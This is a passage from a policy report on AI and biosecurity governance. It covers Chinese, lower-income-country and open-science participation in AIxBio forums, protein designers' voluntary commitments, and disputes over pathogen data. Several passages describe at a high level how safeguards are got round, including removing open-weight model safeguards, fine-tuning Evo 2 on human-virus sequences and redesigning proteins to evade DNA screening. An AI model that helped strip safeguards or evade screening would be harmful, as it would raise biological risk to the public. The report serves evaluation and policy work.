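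Biology is less prominent in the report than in the nongovernmental forums' texts. Zeng and his colleagues treated it as one of several areas of misuse, alongside chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and missiles. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, they proposed that countries agree on which AI risks could threaten human survival and jointly restrict the use of AI in these weapons fields. Countries would also share testing tools to give early warning and set up emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments or halting a model's deployment. Zeng and his colleagues objected that only a few countries take part in cross-border testing of advanced models, and they wanted a system centered on the United Nations with wider participation. The same objection could be made to NTI and Concordia AI's evaluation group, whose evaluators come from China, the EU, the UK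 and the US.

Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University who is not on any of the forums' lists, reached a similar view in an essay on biosafety. She warned that AI models with their safeguards removed could help terrorists obtain or reconstruct dangerous organisms, and she also wanted cooperation to run through the UN. She complained that developing countries struggle to get access to biological databases that matter for safety. Singer and colleagues described the UN as China's traditionally preferred venue for such questions. Chinese experts who join a small invitation-only group in Washington or Cambridge are therefore taking part in a different kind of venue from the one their government usually favors.

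In July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened, representatives signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CGTN, presents the organization as a response to calls from the Global South. The organization covers AI in general, and the announcement does not single out biology.

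China also holds meetings on biological weapons that have little connection with the AIxBio forums. From 18 to 20 November 2025, China and Malaysia co-hosted a workshop in Guangzhou on the Biological Weapons Convention and biosafety in Southeast Asia. Officials and experts from China and ten Southeast Asian countries attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Guangzhou Hosts the Second Regional Workshop on Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025). Sun Yat-sen University organized the workshop with support from the UN's disarmament office. The NTI–CACDA dialogue, held in Beijing the same month, included experts from only two countries, and NTI mentioned no officials. Sun Yat-sen University is not on the nongovernmental forums' lists, so China has at least one academic partner for biological diplomacy that those forums have not visibly brought in.

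### Biological testing in Chinese laboratories

Some of the most relevant Chinese technical work takes place at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which is also missing from the three lists. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI models, including biological and chemical risk. The framework sets early warning indicators and red lines, which are limits that developers should never let a model cross. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against the biological and chemical thresholds, and against others for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

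More recently the laboratory has worked on Intern-BioBreaker, a biological evaluation. Xu Jia, a researcher there, discussed it in Tsinghua CISS's *AI × Bio* (2026), a podcast from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy. The conversation covered a weakness of the simplest safety test, asking a model a dangerous question to see whether it refuses. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and a user who can remove its safeguards will get the answer. This matters a great deal in China because many leading models there have open weights, so anyone can download and modify them. The presenters asked how evaluators could measure uplift, the real improvement in what a user can do.

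Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Chinese researchers have also written about making protein models safer. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, and released its second version in July 2026. In August, it reported that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold. Chinese evaluators would thus come to NTI's new group with published methods to compare, as the group's information rules require.

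The work is uneven, though. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an influential think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety that includes detailed tests of 15 coding models for cyberattacks but doesn't discuss biological or other weapons risks. Concordia AI found the omission surprising because Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, had publicly warned that July about AI misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Singer and colleagues noted that the quality and nature of evaluations by Chinese institutes are sometimes unclear.

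### A channel to policy or a small circle?

A few well-connected people may matter more than a large delegation would. Singer and colleagues interviewed dozens of people and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language sources for their study of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutes that represents China in international talks on AI safety. They found that academics in China often carry policy ideas to high-level leaders. The association's experts include Yao, Fu and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues thought a recent speech by President Xi Jinping suggested that the group might be influencing the leadership. At the 2025 World AI Conference, an official from the state planning agency confirmed that the association had government support.

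Unofficial talks have also helped prepare for official ones before. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's security center did so for the US–China government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. The dialogue's work still informs official discussions, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, although the proposals that the article covers had no official endorsement. Both examples concern military AI and involve Tsinghua rather than the Tianjin center or CACDA. Brookings lists biological risk among the two sides' shared concerns, so unofficial talks on biology could plausibly contribute to official ones in the same way, but this doesn't show that any have.

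Chinese officials are paying more attention to the subject. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in a new Chinese standards roadmap about the abuse of open-source models. In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged AIxBio risks. The experts may have persuaded officials, but the timing would also fit if officials had read the AI companies' own safety reports or watched the models improve.

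The other reading is that these experts represent China abroad and have limited influence at home. Singer and colleagues also gave this reading considerable weight. The association they studied doesn't appear equipped to test models itself, and they thought the government supported it mostly to gain a part in global discussions. At the World Internet Conference where Zeng's report appeared, the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, and not yet the top political leadership, were driving the discussion of extreme risks there. That judgment is more credible because Concordia AI would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

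China's arms control white paper also suggests that CACDA has no quick route into official policy in its own field. The government published it on 27 November 2025, the same month as the Beijing dialogue. It warned about the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but didn't mention AI in its section on biological weapons, an obvious place for the dialogue's influence to appear. Concordia AI attributed the emphasis on chemicals to the government's wish to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemicals it had recently co-hosted, and noted that Chinese government bodies had mentioned AI's biological risks elsewhere. The drafting may also have been finished before the experts met.

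Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat. Kimmel found that AI safety specialists and people who had negotiated with China expected very different things from such talks. He pointed to agreements that nobody could enforce and to a military telephone line that the Chinese side did not answer during the 2023 balloon incident. Both examples involve official channels, which have more authority than anything CACDA or Concordia AI can offer.

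The public evidence supports the first reading better for AI safety in general than for biology. No Chinese or American official has publicly traced a biological policy to NTI's forum, the CACDA dialogue or INHR's working group. An expert who persuaded officials would still have to reach the developers. In May 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander cited an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-source model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Later that month Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracks.

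## How have scientists from lower-income countries taken part?

Most of the people the forums have named from lower-income countries work on policy, and only a few seem to come from laboratories. They share the other members' concern about misuse. But when scientists from these countries meet in their own regions, they usually start with vaccines, outbreak detection and the ownership of data, and discuss biological weapons later or not at all.

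### The named members and signatories

Oyewale Tomori, a virologist, is the Nigerian participant closest to laboratory work. He represents the African Center of Excellence for Genomics of Infectious Diseases at Redeemer's University. In 2020 the center launched Sentinel, a project to combine many kinds of health data and catch outbreaks early. *Artificial intelligence for health security in Africa* (Standley, Breugelmans and colleagues, 2025) cites Sentinel as an example of AI work led from Africa. Tomori and the other Nigerian participants, Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo, Ayodotun Bobadoye and Zakariyau Yusuf, seem to have published little about AIxBio, so their signatures on NTI's rather general statement are the best public evidence of their views.

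Suryesh Namdeo of India has written more. He earned a doctorate in molecular biology in Germany and then moved into science policy, according to his profile at the Centre for Society and Policy at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. In *Emerging biosecurity threats in the age of AI*, published by IndiaBioscience in August 2024, he and Pawan Dhar warned of lower barriers and more capable attackers. NTI's signatories described the same two concerns almost a year later, so NTI evidently didn't have to persuade him of them.

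He has since warned of two dangers that NTI's signatories did not mention. Sarawagi and Namdeo (2026), in *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier*, warned that faked images and coordinated posts could destroy trust in health authorities during an outbreak and delay the response, and that attackers could use AI to steal or alter biological data or tamper with equipment in high-containment laboratories. They also worried about accidents, such as an enthusiast at home following a chatbot's confident but wrong instructions with nobody there to enforce safety rules.

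The other Indian participants, Ravi Panwar and Lakshmy Ramakrishnan, are policy specialists. In a May 2025 article, Ramakrishnan's institution, the Observer Research Foundation (2025), called for red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to find out what existing AI tools could do "in the Indian context". It also called for DNA companies to check who their customers are.

NTI gives no biography for Lobna Ben Khelifa of Applied Science University in Jordan, so it is hard to tell whether she works in a laboratory. AL-Eitan, Jaouni and Mihyar, who work in a genetic engineering department at another Jordanian university, are interested in the subject but are not on NTI's roster. Their 2025 paper, *Addressing Cyberbiosecurity Challenges in the Modern Era of Biotechnology and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews the threat that cyberattacks pose to biological research.

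Maria Espona of Argentina trained as a biologist and now specializes in the Biological Weapons Convention, export controls and the safe handling of dangerous organisms. She co-chairs *Biological Threats in the Age of Emerging Biotechnology*, a National Academies workshop series. According to the series, her organization, ArgIQ, is a nonprofit that promotes methods for improving the quality of information. *South America* (Espona, 2025) compares how the countries of her region have carried out the convention.

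Espona has had a more prominent role elsewhere than any NTI has publicly given to someone from a lower-income country in its forum. The InterAcademy Partnership (2024) met in Trieste in February 2024 to try out a scientific advisory body for the convention. Espona and a scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran were the rapporteurs, and a Ugandan health emergency official was one of four vice-chairs. That meeting was also invitation-only and under the Chatham House Rule, so a closed format doesn't prevent a convener from giving leading roles to people from lower-income countries.

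### The Spirit of Asilomar summit

The February 2025 summit probably brought together more scientists from lower-income countries than any of the other forums, though the published accounts give no breakdown by country. The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB), an intergovernmental body based in Trieste, noted in *The Future of Biotech Governance* that nobody from the Global South took part in 1975. People from 16 of its member states attended in 2025. Before the summit, Luis Campos, the Rice historian who led the organizing, spoke about the plans at a biotechnology institute in Addis Ababa.

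Margaret Karembu, who directs ISAAA AfriCenter in Nairobi, described herself as one of "the few Africans" among more than 300 participants at the summit. Other Africans there included Kassahun Tesfaye, vice-president of ICGEB's board, and Nhlanhla Msomi, its governor for South Africa. These were mostly senior people who already held international positions. The 60 places for next-generation leaders brought in younger scientists, such as the Indian rice researcher Kutubuddin Molla. He later wrote *The Spirit of Asilomar* (2025), a paper on the summit's lessons, with colleagues in Kenya, Indonesia and elsewhere.

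Some of them did substantial work there. Karembu chaired a group on communication, which concluded that developers, scientists and the media had shaped the public story of biotechnology more than the people it was meant to benefit had. Wasim Sajjad of Pakistan's National University of Medical Sciences wrote a two-page primer on biological weapons and pathogen research. According to the Global Young Academy's *GYA Executive Committee members revisit the "Spirit of Asilomar"*, he also helped define red lines, the experiments that scientists should not do.

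Karembu also joined a working group that asked how to achieve equity between the global North and South in access to biotechnology and in the power to shape it. Its main answers were global cooperation, equitable access and development, and responsive innovation. These aims are broad, and in her account she doesn't mention who would pay for them or which tools would be shared.

In the next room, a group discussed AI models that have learned from natural DNA sequences and can write new ones. Participants thought it unclear which forms of governance would ensure equity, and what risks, "if any", the new sequences carried. Karembu came away convinced that people needed to know who would "develop, own, and control" the next generation of models. Researchers from Rice University who helped lead two of the AI groups gave more attention to misuse. One group discussed Evo 2, a model of genome sequences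 whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had added such data and posted the resulting model online. The accounts don't conflict, since several groups met under the AI theme, but a participant's impression depended a good deal on which group they joined.

Abugu (2025), a next-generation leader who studied biochemistry in Nigeria before her graduate work in the United States, found no consensus at the summit. She wrote that people from very different backgrounds kept asking who gets to set the agenda for biotechnology. She also thought that scientific jargon excluded the people scientists want to serve and hid whose concerns counted.

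### Twenty-seven entreaties

The summit ended without a joint statement. Over the next three months, participants drafted and revised 27 entreaties, each endorsed by at least 10 percent of attendees, and Rice University's library archived them. The main one on AI is "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology". Yana Bromberg, Michael Imperiale and Russ Altman, who chaired the AI theme, led the work, and Todd Treangen and Vicky Yao of Rice helped write it. The entreaty proposes building safeguards into new applications so that others could trace harmful outputs, and screening DNA orders for dangerous designs, including ones nobody had seen before. Companies would also keep confidential logs of orders for biological molecules and could disclose them selectively.

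They also proposed data access levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, with tighter access for riskier models. They accepted that levels alone would not be enough and suggested adding user credentials, encryption, watermarks and warnings about suspicious users. Somebody would have to decide who qualifies for access, which bears on Karembu's question about control. Rice University's summary doesn't cover how a scientist at a little-known institution in a poor country would get credentials.

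The entreaty closest to the equity debate is a video, which *A Statement of Shared Stewardship* (Lee, Chen and Kong, 2025) credits to participants in the summit's track on Indigenous biotechnologies. Younger participants had also discussed bioprospecting, in which outsiders profit from the biological resources of places such as the Amazon. Indigenous rights overlap with the interests of lower-income countries, but many Indigenous communities live in rich countries. A statement about stewardship also does not replace an agreement on access to AI models.

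The endorsement rule limited small delegations, perhaps unintentionally. A few Africans could not have published an entreaty of their own without persuading about two dozen others to join them. But a text could also appear without most participants' endorsement, so minority views had a better chance than in a single consensus statement.

In *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, Bossu (2025) criticized the summit as a closed-door event with 300 selected participants, most of them researchers in biotechnology and AI. Writing for Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors genetically modified organisms, she asked whether the lack of a joint statement was an admission of failure. She complained that nobody proposed a moratorium like the one scientists adopted in the 1970s, and that the AI entreaty consisted of non-binding recommendations. She also cited a participant who said that people talked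 mainly about how to win the public's trust, and less about safety or ethics. Bossu is right that participants were selected, since the organizers approved registrations and turned away at least one critic. Her point about the joint statement is weaker, because the organizers had planned for separate texts from the start.

### Forums convened elsewhere

A month before NTI's forum first met, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the World Health Organization and Germany's Robert Koch Institute held a workshop in Addis Ababa on health security in African Union states. Standley and colleagues based an article on the workshop's AI panel. The article begins with what AI could do for epidemic preparedness. Its section on risks mentions misuse near the end, after computing costs, biased data and privacy.

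Half of the paper's 18 authors gave an affiliation with CEPI, the vaccine funder, and five gave an African one, so it is not a purely African account. Andrew Hebbeler, the corresponding author, is also a member of NTI's forum, so at least one member had heard these arguments before the forum issued its statement.

Indian policy circles were discussing the cyber risks in Sarawagi and Namdeo's article before NTI's forum began. In September 2022 Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, held an online workshop on weaknesses in the computer systems that biotechnology relies on. Its partners included a policy center at the Indian Institute of Science. Later that year Carnegie India worked with NTI on a closed roundtable about protecting biotechnology while expanding the bioeconomy.

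Before India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Greg Butchello of NTI complained that the combination of AI and biology wasn't getting enough attention. At least one session did address it. According to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026), the panelists argued that Indian science is too varied for one central authority to oversee. They wanted to give more power to biosafety officers and information-security units in the institutions where the work takes place. INHR, by contrast, had advised each government to designate a single authoritative body as its technical contact on AIxBio, though a country could do both.

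Biological risk is harder to find in larger regional meetings. In 2026, the Indian National Science Academy convened an online forum of academies from the BRICS group and partner countries to prepare a declaration on AI. BioSpectrum India's *10 countries come together to draw up roadmap for Global South* (2026) lists each academy's priorities. Egypt's academy stressed food, health care and energy, Indonesia's stressed disaster warning, and Ethiopia's stressed research partnerships and cybersecurity. South Africa's was concerned about cost and supported open-source models. Biological misuse was not among the priorities. Its absence may only reflect the meeting's broad theme, sustainable development, but the meeting was an obvious opportunity to raise the subject, and some of the countries have experts in NTI's forum.

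African meetings on AI safety have started with different dangers. Speakers at a September 2025 webinar of the Global Center on AI Governance discussed weak cybersecurity, poor data literacy and weak governance, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025).

Southeast Asia and Latin America seem to have no comparable forum of their own. Ayelet Berman, who works on health security in Southeast Asia, sits on NTI's forum, but her university is in Singapore, a high-income country.

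### What they ask for

Participants and their colleagues make four kinds of request, each with different practical obstacles. Access to tools and data is the most expensive to meet. Standley and colleagues pointed out that large models need costly hardware, cooling, steady electricity, internet connections and skilled staff, and that less than 40 percent of Africans regularly use the internet, compared with almost 70 percent of people worldwide. African universities already teach digital skills, but their graduates often lack the equipment and money to use them. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed distributed cloud computing, more diverse training data and open training programs, and argued that risks will multiply if only a handful of countries make the rules and control the infrastructure.

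Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention gives poorer countries a legal basis for asking others to share tools, because it commits states to cooperate in the peaceful exchange of biological knowledge and technology. At the convention's December 2025 meeting in Geneva, Natalie Kiilu of LML, a Cambridge University center for law, medicine and the life sciences, presented a poster on obstacles to such exchanges, drawing on work in sub-Saharan Africa. She attended in a delegation of young specialists that NTI had selected. NTI's signatories described the possible benefits of AI for health and economic development but didn't ask anyone to share tools with poorer countries.

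Requests for laboratory and screening capacity are closer to the forums' own agenda. Sarawagi and Namdeo wanted Indian DNA makers to adopt global standards for screening sequences and customers, and wanted similar checks at companies that make proteins and small molecules. They also wanted India to be able to do its own evaluations of AI models for biological threats. Namdeo's center runs a year-long, part-time course to train specialists in the life sciences, security and policy.

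For countries that don't develop AI models, controlling laboratory supplies may be the most practical safeguard. Standley and colleagues explained that a model usually produces a design or a set of instructions, and that the best point to intervene is when somebody tries to turn it into a physical product. A government can regulate purchases of equipment and materials even if it has no influence over a developer in California or Hangzhou.

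Disease surveillance is the request with the clearest immediate benefit. Africa had 180 public health emergencies in 2023, and 90 percent of them were infectious diseases. Africa CDC already uses machine learning to search public health data for signs of an outbreak, and a bioinformatics network connects 28 partners in 16 African countries. But Standley and colleagues also pointed to Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza cases from web searches. It overestimated cases in some seasons and missed the 2009 pandemic, and Google abandoned it in 2015. A health ministry that relied on such a system without checking it against ordinary case reports could respond to the wrong outbreak.

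The fourth request is for control of locally collected data. In Abuja at the end of August 2026, Oladipo Kolawole, an infectious disease specialist, argued that Africa must own its genomic data and use them to develop its own AI tools, according to Peoples Gazette's *Africa must own genomic data, AI tools for public health, experts say* (2026). This matters for medicine as well as politics, since models work less well for people missing from the training data. Standley and colleagues gave the example of automated skin cancer diagnosis, where image collections contain too few pictures of darker skin.

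Control and accuracy can conflict, though. If a country keeps its sequences to itself, foreign models will continue to perform badly there. Standley and colleagues favored sharing data within Africa, which would require countries to make their data protection laws compatible. Under the data access levels proposed after Asilomar, laboratories that collected dangerous pathogen sequences might have to ask someone abroad for permission to use models trained on them.

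### Do the risks come for free?

This evidence supports the participant who told NTI's forum in April 2024 that the benefits of AI would take investment. Surveillance tools, vaccine research and local models all need money that many health systems don't have. Some benefits cost little, such as predicting a protein's structure with a free model, but turning a prediction into a vaccine still takes a laboratory and a factory.

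The claim that the risks "will come for free" is true of exposure to them. A pathogen designed with AI and released in Europe could reach a country with no AI industry, and anyone with a phone can receive false health information. The claim is less true of an attack prepared inside a poor country, because the shortages of equipment, electricity and trained staff that hold back vaccine research would also hold back an attacker. Standley and colleagues thought it debatable whether knowledge from chatbots could lead to dangerous outcomes. They were more concerned about biodesign tools, which demand more skill.

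Protection also takes resources, which helps explain why governments have done little. Tina Wünn reported in NTI's *Risky Business* in December 2024 that only 27 percent of the 141 Global South countries she assessed had a national AI strategy, and that none of the strategies covered biosecurity. Sarawagi and Namdeo observed that policymakers with limited resources see the problem as futuristic and deal with more immediate ones first. A ministry that has to choose between an endemic disease and an uncertain future epidemic has good reason to start with the disease, and better outbreak detection would help with both.

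In March 2024 protein designers published voluntary principles for the responsible use of AI in their field. Almost a year later, no scientist based in Africa had signed as a designer, although several had joined as supporters. The same gap in priorities may explain this. Standley and colleagues suggested that the organizers had not engaged African scientists enough, or that the principles didn't match their priorities.

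### An evaluation group without them

The working group on evaluations that NTI and Concordia AI launched in August 2026 has members only from China, the EU, the UK and the US. There is a practical case for this, since the group compares testing methods and needs people who run such tests, most of whom probably work in those places. A member with no evaluations to compare would have little to do, and inviting someone only for balance could be tokenism. Wünn advised countries in the Global South to press for rules where developers build the models, and more consistent testing there would protect those countries too.

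How much a chatbot adds to what someone could already do, known as uplift, depends on what other help they have. It may add less for a student with a good library and an experienced supervisor than for one who has neither, although the second student is also less likely to have a laboratory. Evaluators who recruit volunteers only in rich countries can't measure that difference. They may also miss weaknesses in a model's safeguards in languages they don't test.

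Exclusion also makes it harder for other countries to start evaluating models. Sarawagi and Namdeo want India to do so, and the Observer Research Foundation wants tests that take account of India's own security arrangements. Joining the group would be an easy way to learn how. Namdeo or Tomori could comment when the results reach the full forum, but by then the group may have settled its reporting template.

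The argument for a narrow membership is strongest for the technical comparisons and much weaker for the planned exercise on releasing a model. That exercise depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, and people in Lagos or Dhaka would be exposed to an outbreak too.

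## Were advocates of open science in the room?

Scientists who build biological AI models and want to share most of them freely have had some contact with the AIxBio forums, and they have a forum of their own. But the published lists seem to include nobody known mainly for opposing restrictions on releasing AI models, although several of the forums' proposals would limit who can use a model or the data behind it.

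### The case for openness

A developer can share a model's code, its training data and its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and adapt the model. Many biologists work this way. In Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models that came out after September 2024, about one in five was adapted from an existing model. Fifty-eight of them started from ESM-2, a single family of protein models. Laboratories that couldn't build on each other's work would have to repeat much of it.

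Openness also lets outsiders check developers' claims, including those about safety. The developers of Evo 2, the genome model discussed at Asilomar, kept certain viruses out of its training data, and other researchers could test how well this worked because they could download the model. Some of those researchers now want limits on data, so the case for limits rests partly on evidence from an open release.

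Software that could design a toxin can also design an antitoxin, a diagnostic test or a treatment. *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026), in which the protein-design community Rosetta Commons summarizes a *Nature* feature, reports that many scientists think AI helps biodefense more than it helps attackers. An attacker still has to make the molecule. When researchers used AI to redesign proteins so that DNA screening would miss them, simple proteins often kept their function but enzymes didn't work. Defenders also have to make what they design, but they have well-equipped laboratories and don't need to hide. Some experts also warned that badly designed safeguards would most hurt researchers with few resources, who rely on open software.

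Keeping a model closed may not work for long either. In 2024 Google DeepMind offered AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, through its own server. Many scientists objected when *Nature* published the work without the code. NTI noted that an open-source competitor, Boltz-1, came out six months after AlphaFold 3. A six-month delay could still help if a model turned out to be dangerous and governments used the time to prepare.

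### The case for limits

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user, tighten a filter or withdraw the model when it learns of a danger. A developer that releases a model's weights openly can do none of this once people have downloaded them. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes the same problem with pathogen data, which regulators can't take back once they are on the open web.

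Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. If developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, someone can add them later by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe an experiment in which some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The modified model was better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses, held back for the test, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This is still some way from designing a working virus, and Bloomfield and colleagues called the evidence early.

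Only some tools raise this concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the results of an earlier assessment of 57 advanced tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, including several with functions such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 needed case-by-case review. The other 29, about half, got neither rating, which is an argument for narrow limits.

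Narrow limits would still affect useful research. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which sets out the main alternative to open release, gives the example of a tool that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers would want it at the start of an outbreak, and so would someone trying to design a worse variant.

### Two kinds of supporter

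Supporters of open science disagree about whether governments or developers should ever restrict a model. Many people who build biological models accept limits on a model that poses a specific danger. Others want to leave the models unrestricted and control the physical steps that come afterwards. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, took this position in March 2024. DailyAI quoted his post urging governments to regulate protein synthesis machines, "not the AI research itself", an idea he said he had also promoted at the UK's AI Safety Summit.

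Some opponents of restrictions also distrust the research on biological risk. Smith, in a comment on the discussion site GreaterWrong, quoted a critic who accused funders of paying for studies to support a goal they already had, "Ban open source AI". Smith answered that the funder Open Philanthropy had also paid for research concluding that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk and that access controls do little to reduce it. That is a fair answer about the funder, but it doesn't show whether forums invite people who share the critic's view.

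The lists suggest that advocates of open science mostly aren't invited, or don't accept. NTI's roster has nobody from Hugging Face, whose website is one of the main places to share open models, or from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that develops open language models. Neither organization endorsed INHR's recommendations. Someone from an open-model group could still be among NTI's unnamed members or have attended its 2024 session on biodesign tools.

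Protein designers have somewhat closer ties to the forums. George Church signed both NTI's statement and the commitments that protein designers drew up in 2024. Haotian Guo, who also signed the commitments, works at Ailurus Bio, which is probably the same British company that endorsed INHR's text.

### The protein designers' own forum

On 25 October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, directed by David Baker, held a summit on AI safety in protein science. The guests included ethicists, science publishers and representatives of the White House science office, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the 1975 Asilomar meeting was the organizers' "explicit model".

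The organizers released *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* at a protein-design conference in Boston on 8 March 2024. Ten people prepared the text, but only two, Jeffrey Gray of Johns Hopkins University and Alexander Rives of New York University, are listed as signatories. The others include Andrew Hebbeler of CEPI and Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, both now members of NTI's forum. So the designers hosted the process and signed the document, but policy specialists and a funder's representative helped write it.

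The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 131 signatories soon after the release. The number had reached 154 by mid-March, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), and 186 by April 2025. Only researchers who actively develop such tools may sign, but anyone may join a separate list of supporters. The Decoder counted LeCun as a signatory, but the statement lists him as a supporter, along with Katie Link of Hugging Face. EleutherAI is on neither list. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, but two people from the company had signed by April 2025.

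Four of the 19 people on NTI's roster are also supporters of the commitments: Hebbeler, Qureshi, James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, and Piers Millett of IBBIS. None of the 186 signatories is on the roster. The people the two forums share are therefore specialists in funding, policy and DNA supply, not the scientists who decide whether to release a protein-design model.

### What the designers promised

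Signatories to the ten commitments promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that follow industry-standard screening, and to help improve that screening. They also promise to evaluate their own software, report worrying research practices and review the risks at regular, secure meetings. The commitments emphasize DNA because the designers, like LeCun, argue that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. The Institute for Protein Design has since called for suppliers to screen and log every DNA sequence they make.

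The text covers the release of models only in general terms. The signatories agreed that developers should start from the principle of openness, assess the risks of sharing a model, its weights or its training data, and limit distribution when they find "meaningful and unresolved risks". They added that nobody should overstate the risks or use them to limit open science without justification. But they didn't define a meaningful risk or list any abilities that would rule out an open release. They asked for evaluations by scientific experts, without requiring those experts to be independent of the developer. They also didn't discuss what a developer should do if somebody else modifies a model after its release, as happened with Evo 2.

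*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the commitments as long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions. The designers had some reason to avoid specifics, since protein-design tools were changing quickly and a threshold set in March 2024 could have been obsolete within a year. The vagueness also allowed scientists who disagreed about releasing models to sign the same document, because a signatory who never withheld a model and one who withheld several could both claim to be keeping the commitments.

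Researchers who build these tools have also given their views directly to government. In January 2025, Rosetta Commons (2025) answered a US government request for information about the safe development of chemical and biological models, drawing on a roundtable in Washington State, a workshop in Copenhagen and a survey of its members. Scientists and policymakers met the same month at an event whose partners included CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Open Molecular Software Foundation, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025). A workshop the next day led to *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, which recommends actions for scientists, policy specialists and funders and covers, among other topics, how to make DNA screening work against AI-designed sequences.

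### Has anyone checked?

Nobody seems to have published a check of whether the signatories kept their promises. The organizers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce them, and a signature doesn't bind the signatory's employer. The promise about DNA suppliers would be hard to check from outside, since only the laboratory and the supplier know about an order. As a remedy, the drafters suggested that journals require screening as a condition of publication.

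Epoch AI's survey is the closest thing to a check, although it covers the whole field and doesn't identify signatories. Only 2.5 percent of the 1,196 models had a documented risk assessment, and 3.2 percent had any documented safeguard. Leading general-purpose language models made up over half of those with safeguards, and only 1.4 percent of the other models had them. Villalobos and Atanasov reported in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* that fewer than 3 percent of the more than 360 models in an earlier Epoch dataset had safeguards.

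These figures probably understate what developers do. Some may assess a model without mentioning it in the paper, and most biological models may be too harmless to need a safeguard. Epoch AI used AI tools to extract the information about most of the models. Its staff checked by hand every model with a reported safeguard, but this wouldn't catch safeguards the tools missed. Sentinel Bio, whose representative helped draft the commitments, also paid for the survey. Even so, the signatories promised to evaluate their software continuously and to disclose risks when they publish it, and if developers across the field did this routinely, more of their papers would mention it.

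The best-known open models seem to fit the commitments better. Signatories work at the Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, and at EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3. Both organizations left viral data out of the versions they released openly, though they might have done so without the commitments.

Other projects could make a real check easier. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) contains between 10 and 20 examples of how developers describe their precautions. For AlphaFold 3, it lists expert consultations, tests for dangerous uses and a login requirement. RAND is building a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, though it won't certify that a tool is safe.

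### The dispute over pathogen data

The dispute of 2025 and 2026 has been about two measures. Developers can filter their training data, as EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute did, or governments and funders can restrict who gets the data. Filtering is voluntary, and a user can undo it if the missing data are public. This is the main reason some researchers now want access restricted.

Filtering training data has worked well in language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models trained without text related to biological threats. They kept their general knowledge but did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The paper also found that filtering was a strong defense against fine-tuning. Filtering may be weaker in biological models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*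 (2026), earlier work had not settled how well filtering resists tampering in those models, or whether it has a larger effect in larger models, as it does in language models. One possible reason for a difference is that viral sequences are readily available for training in public databases, while the text needed to rebuild a language model's knowledge is scattered.

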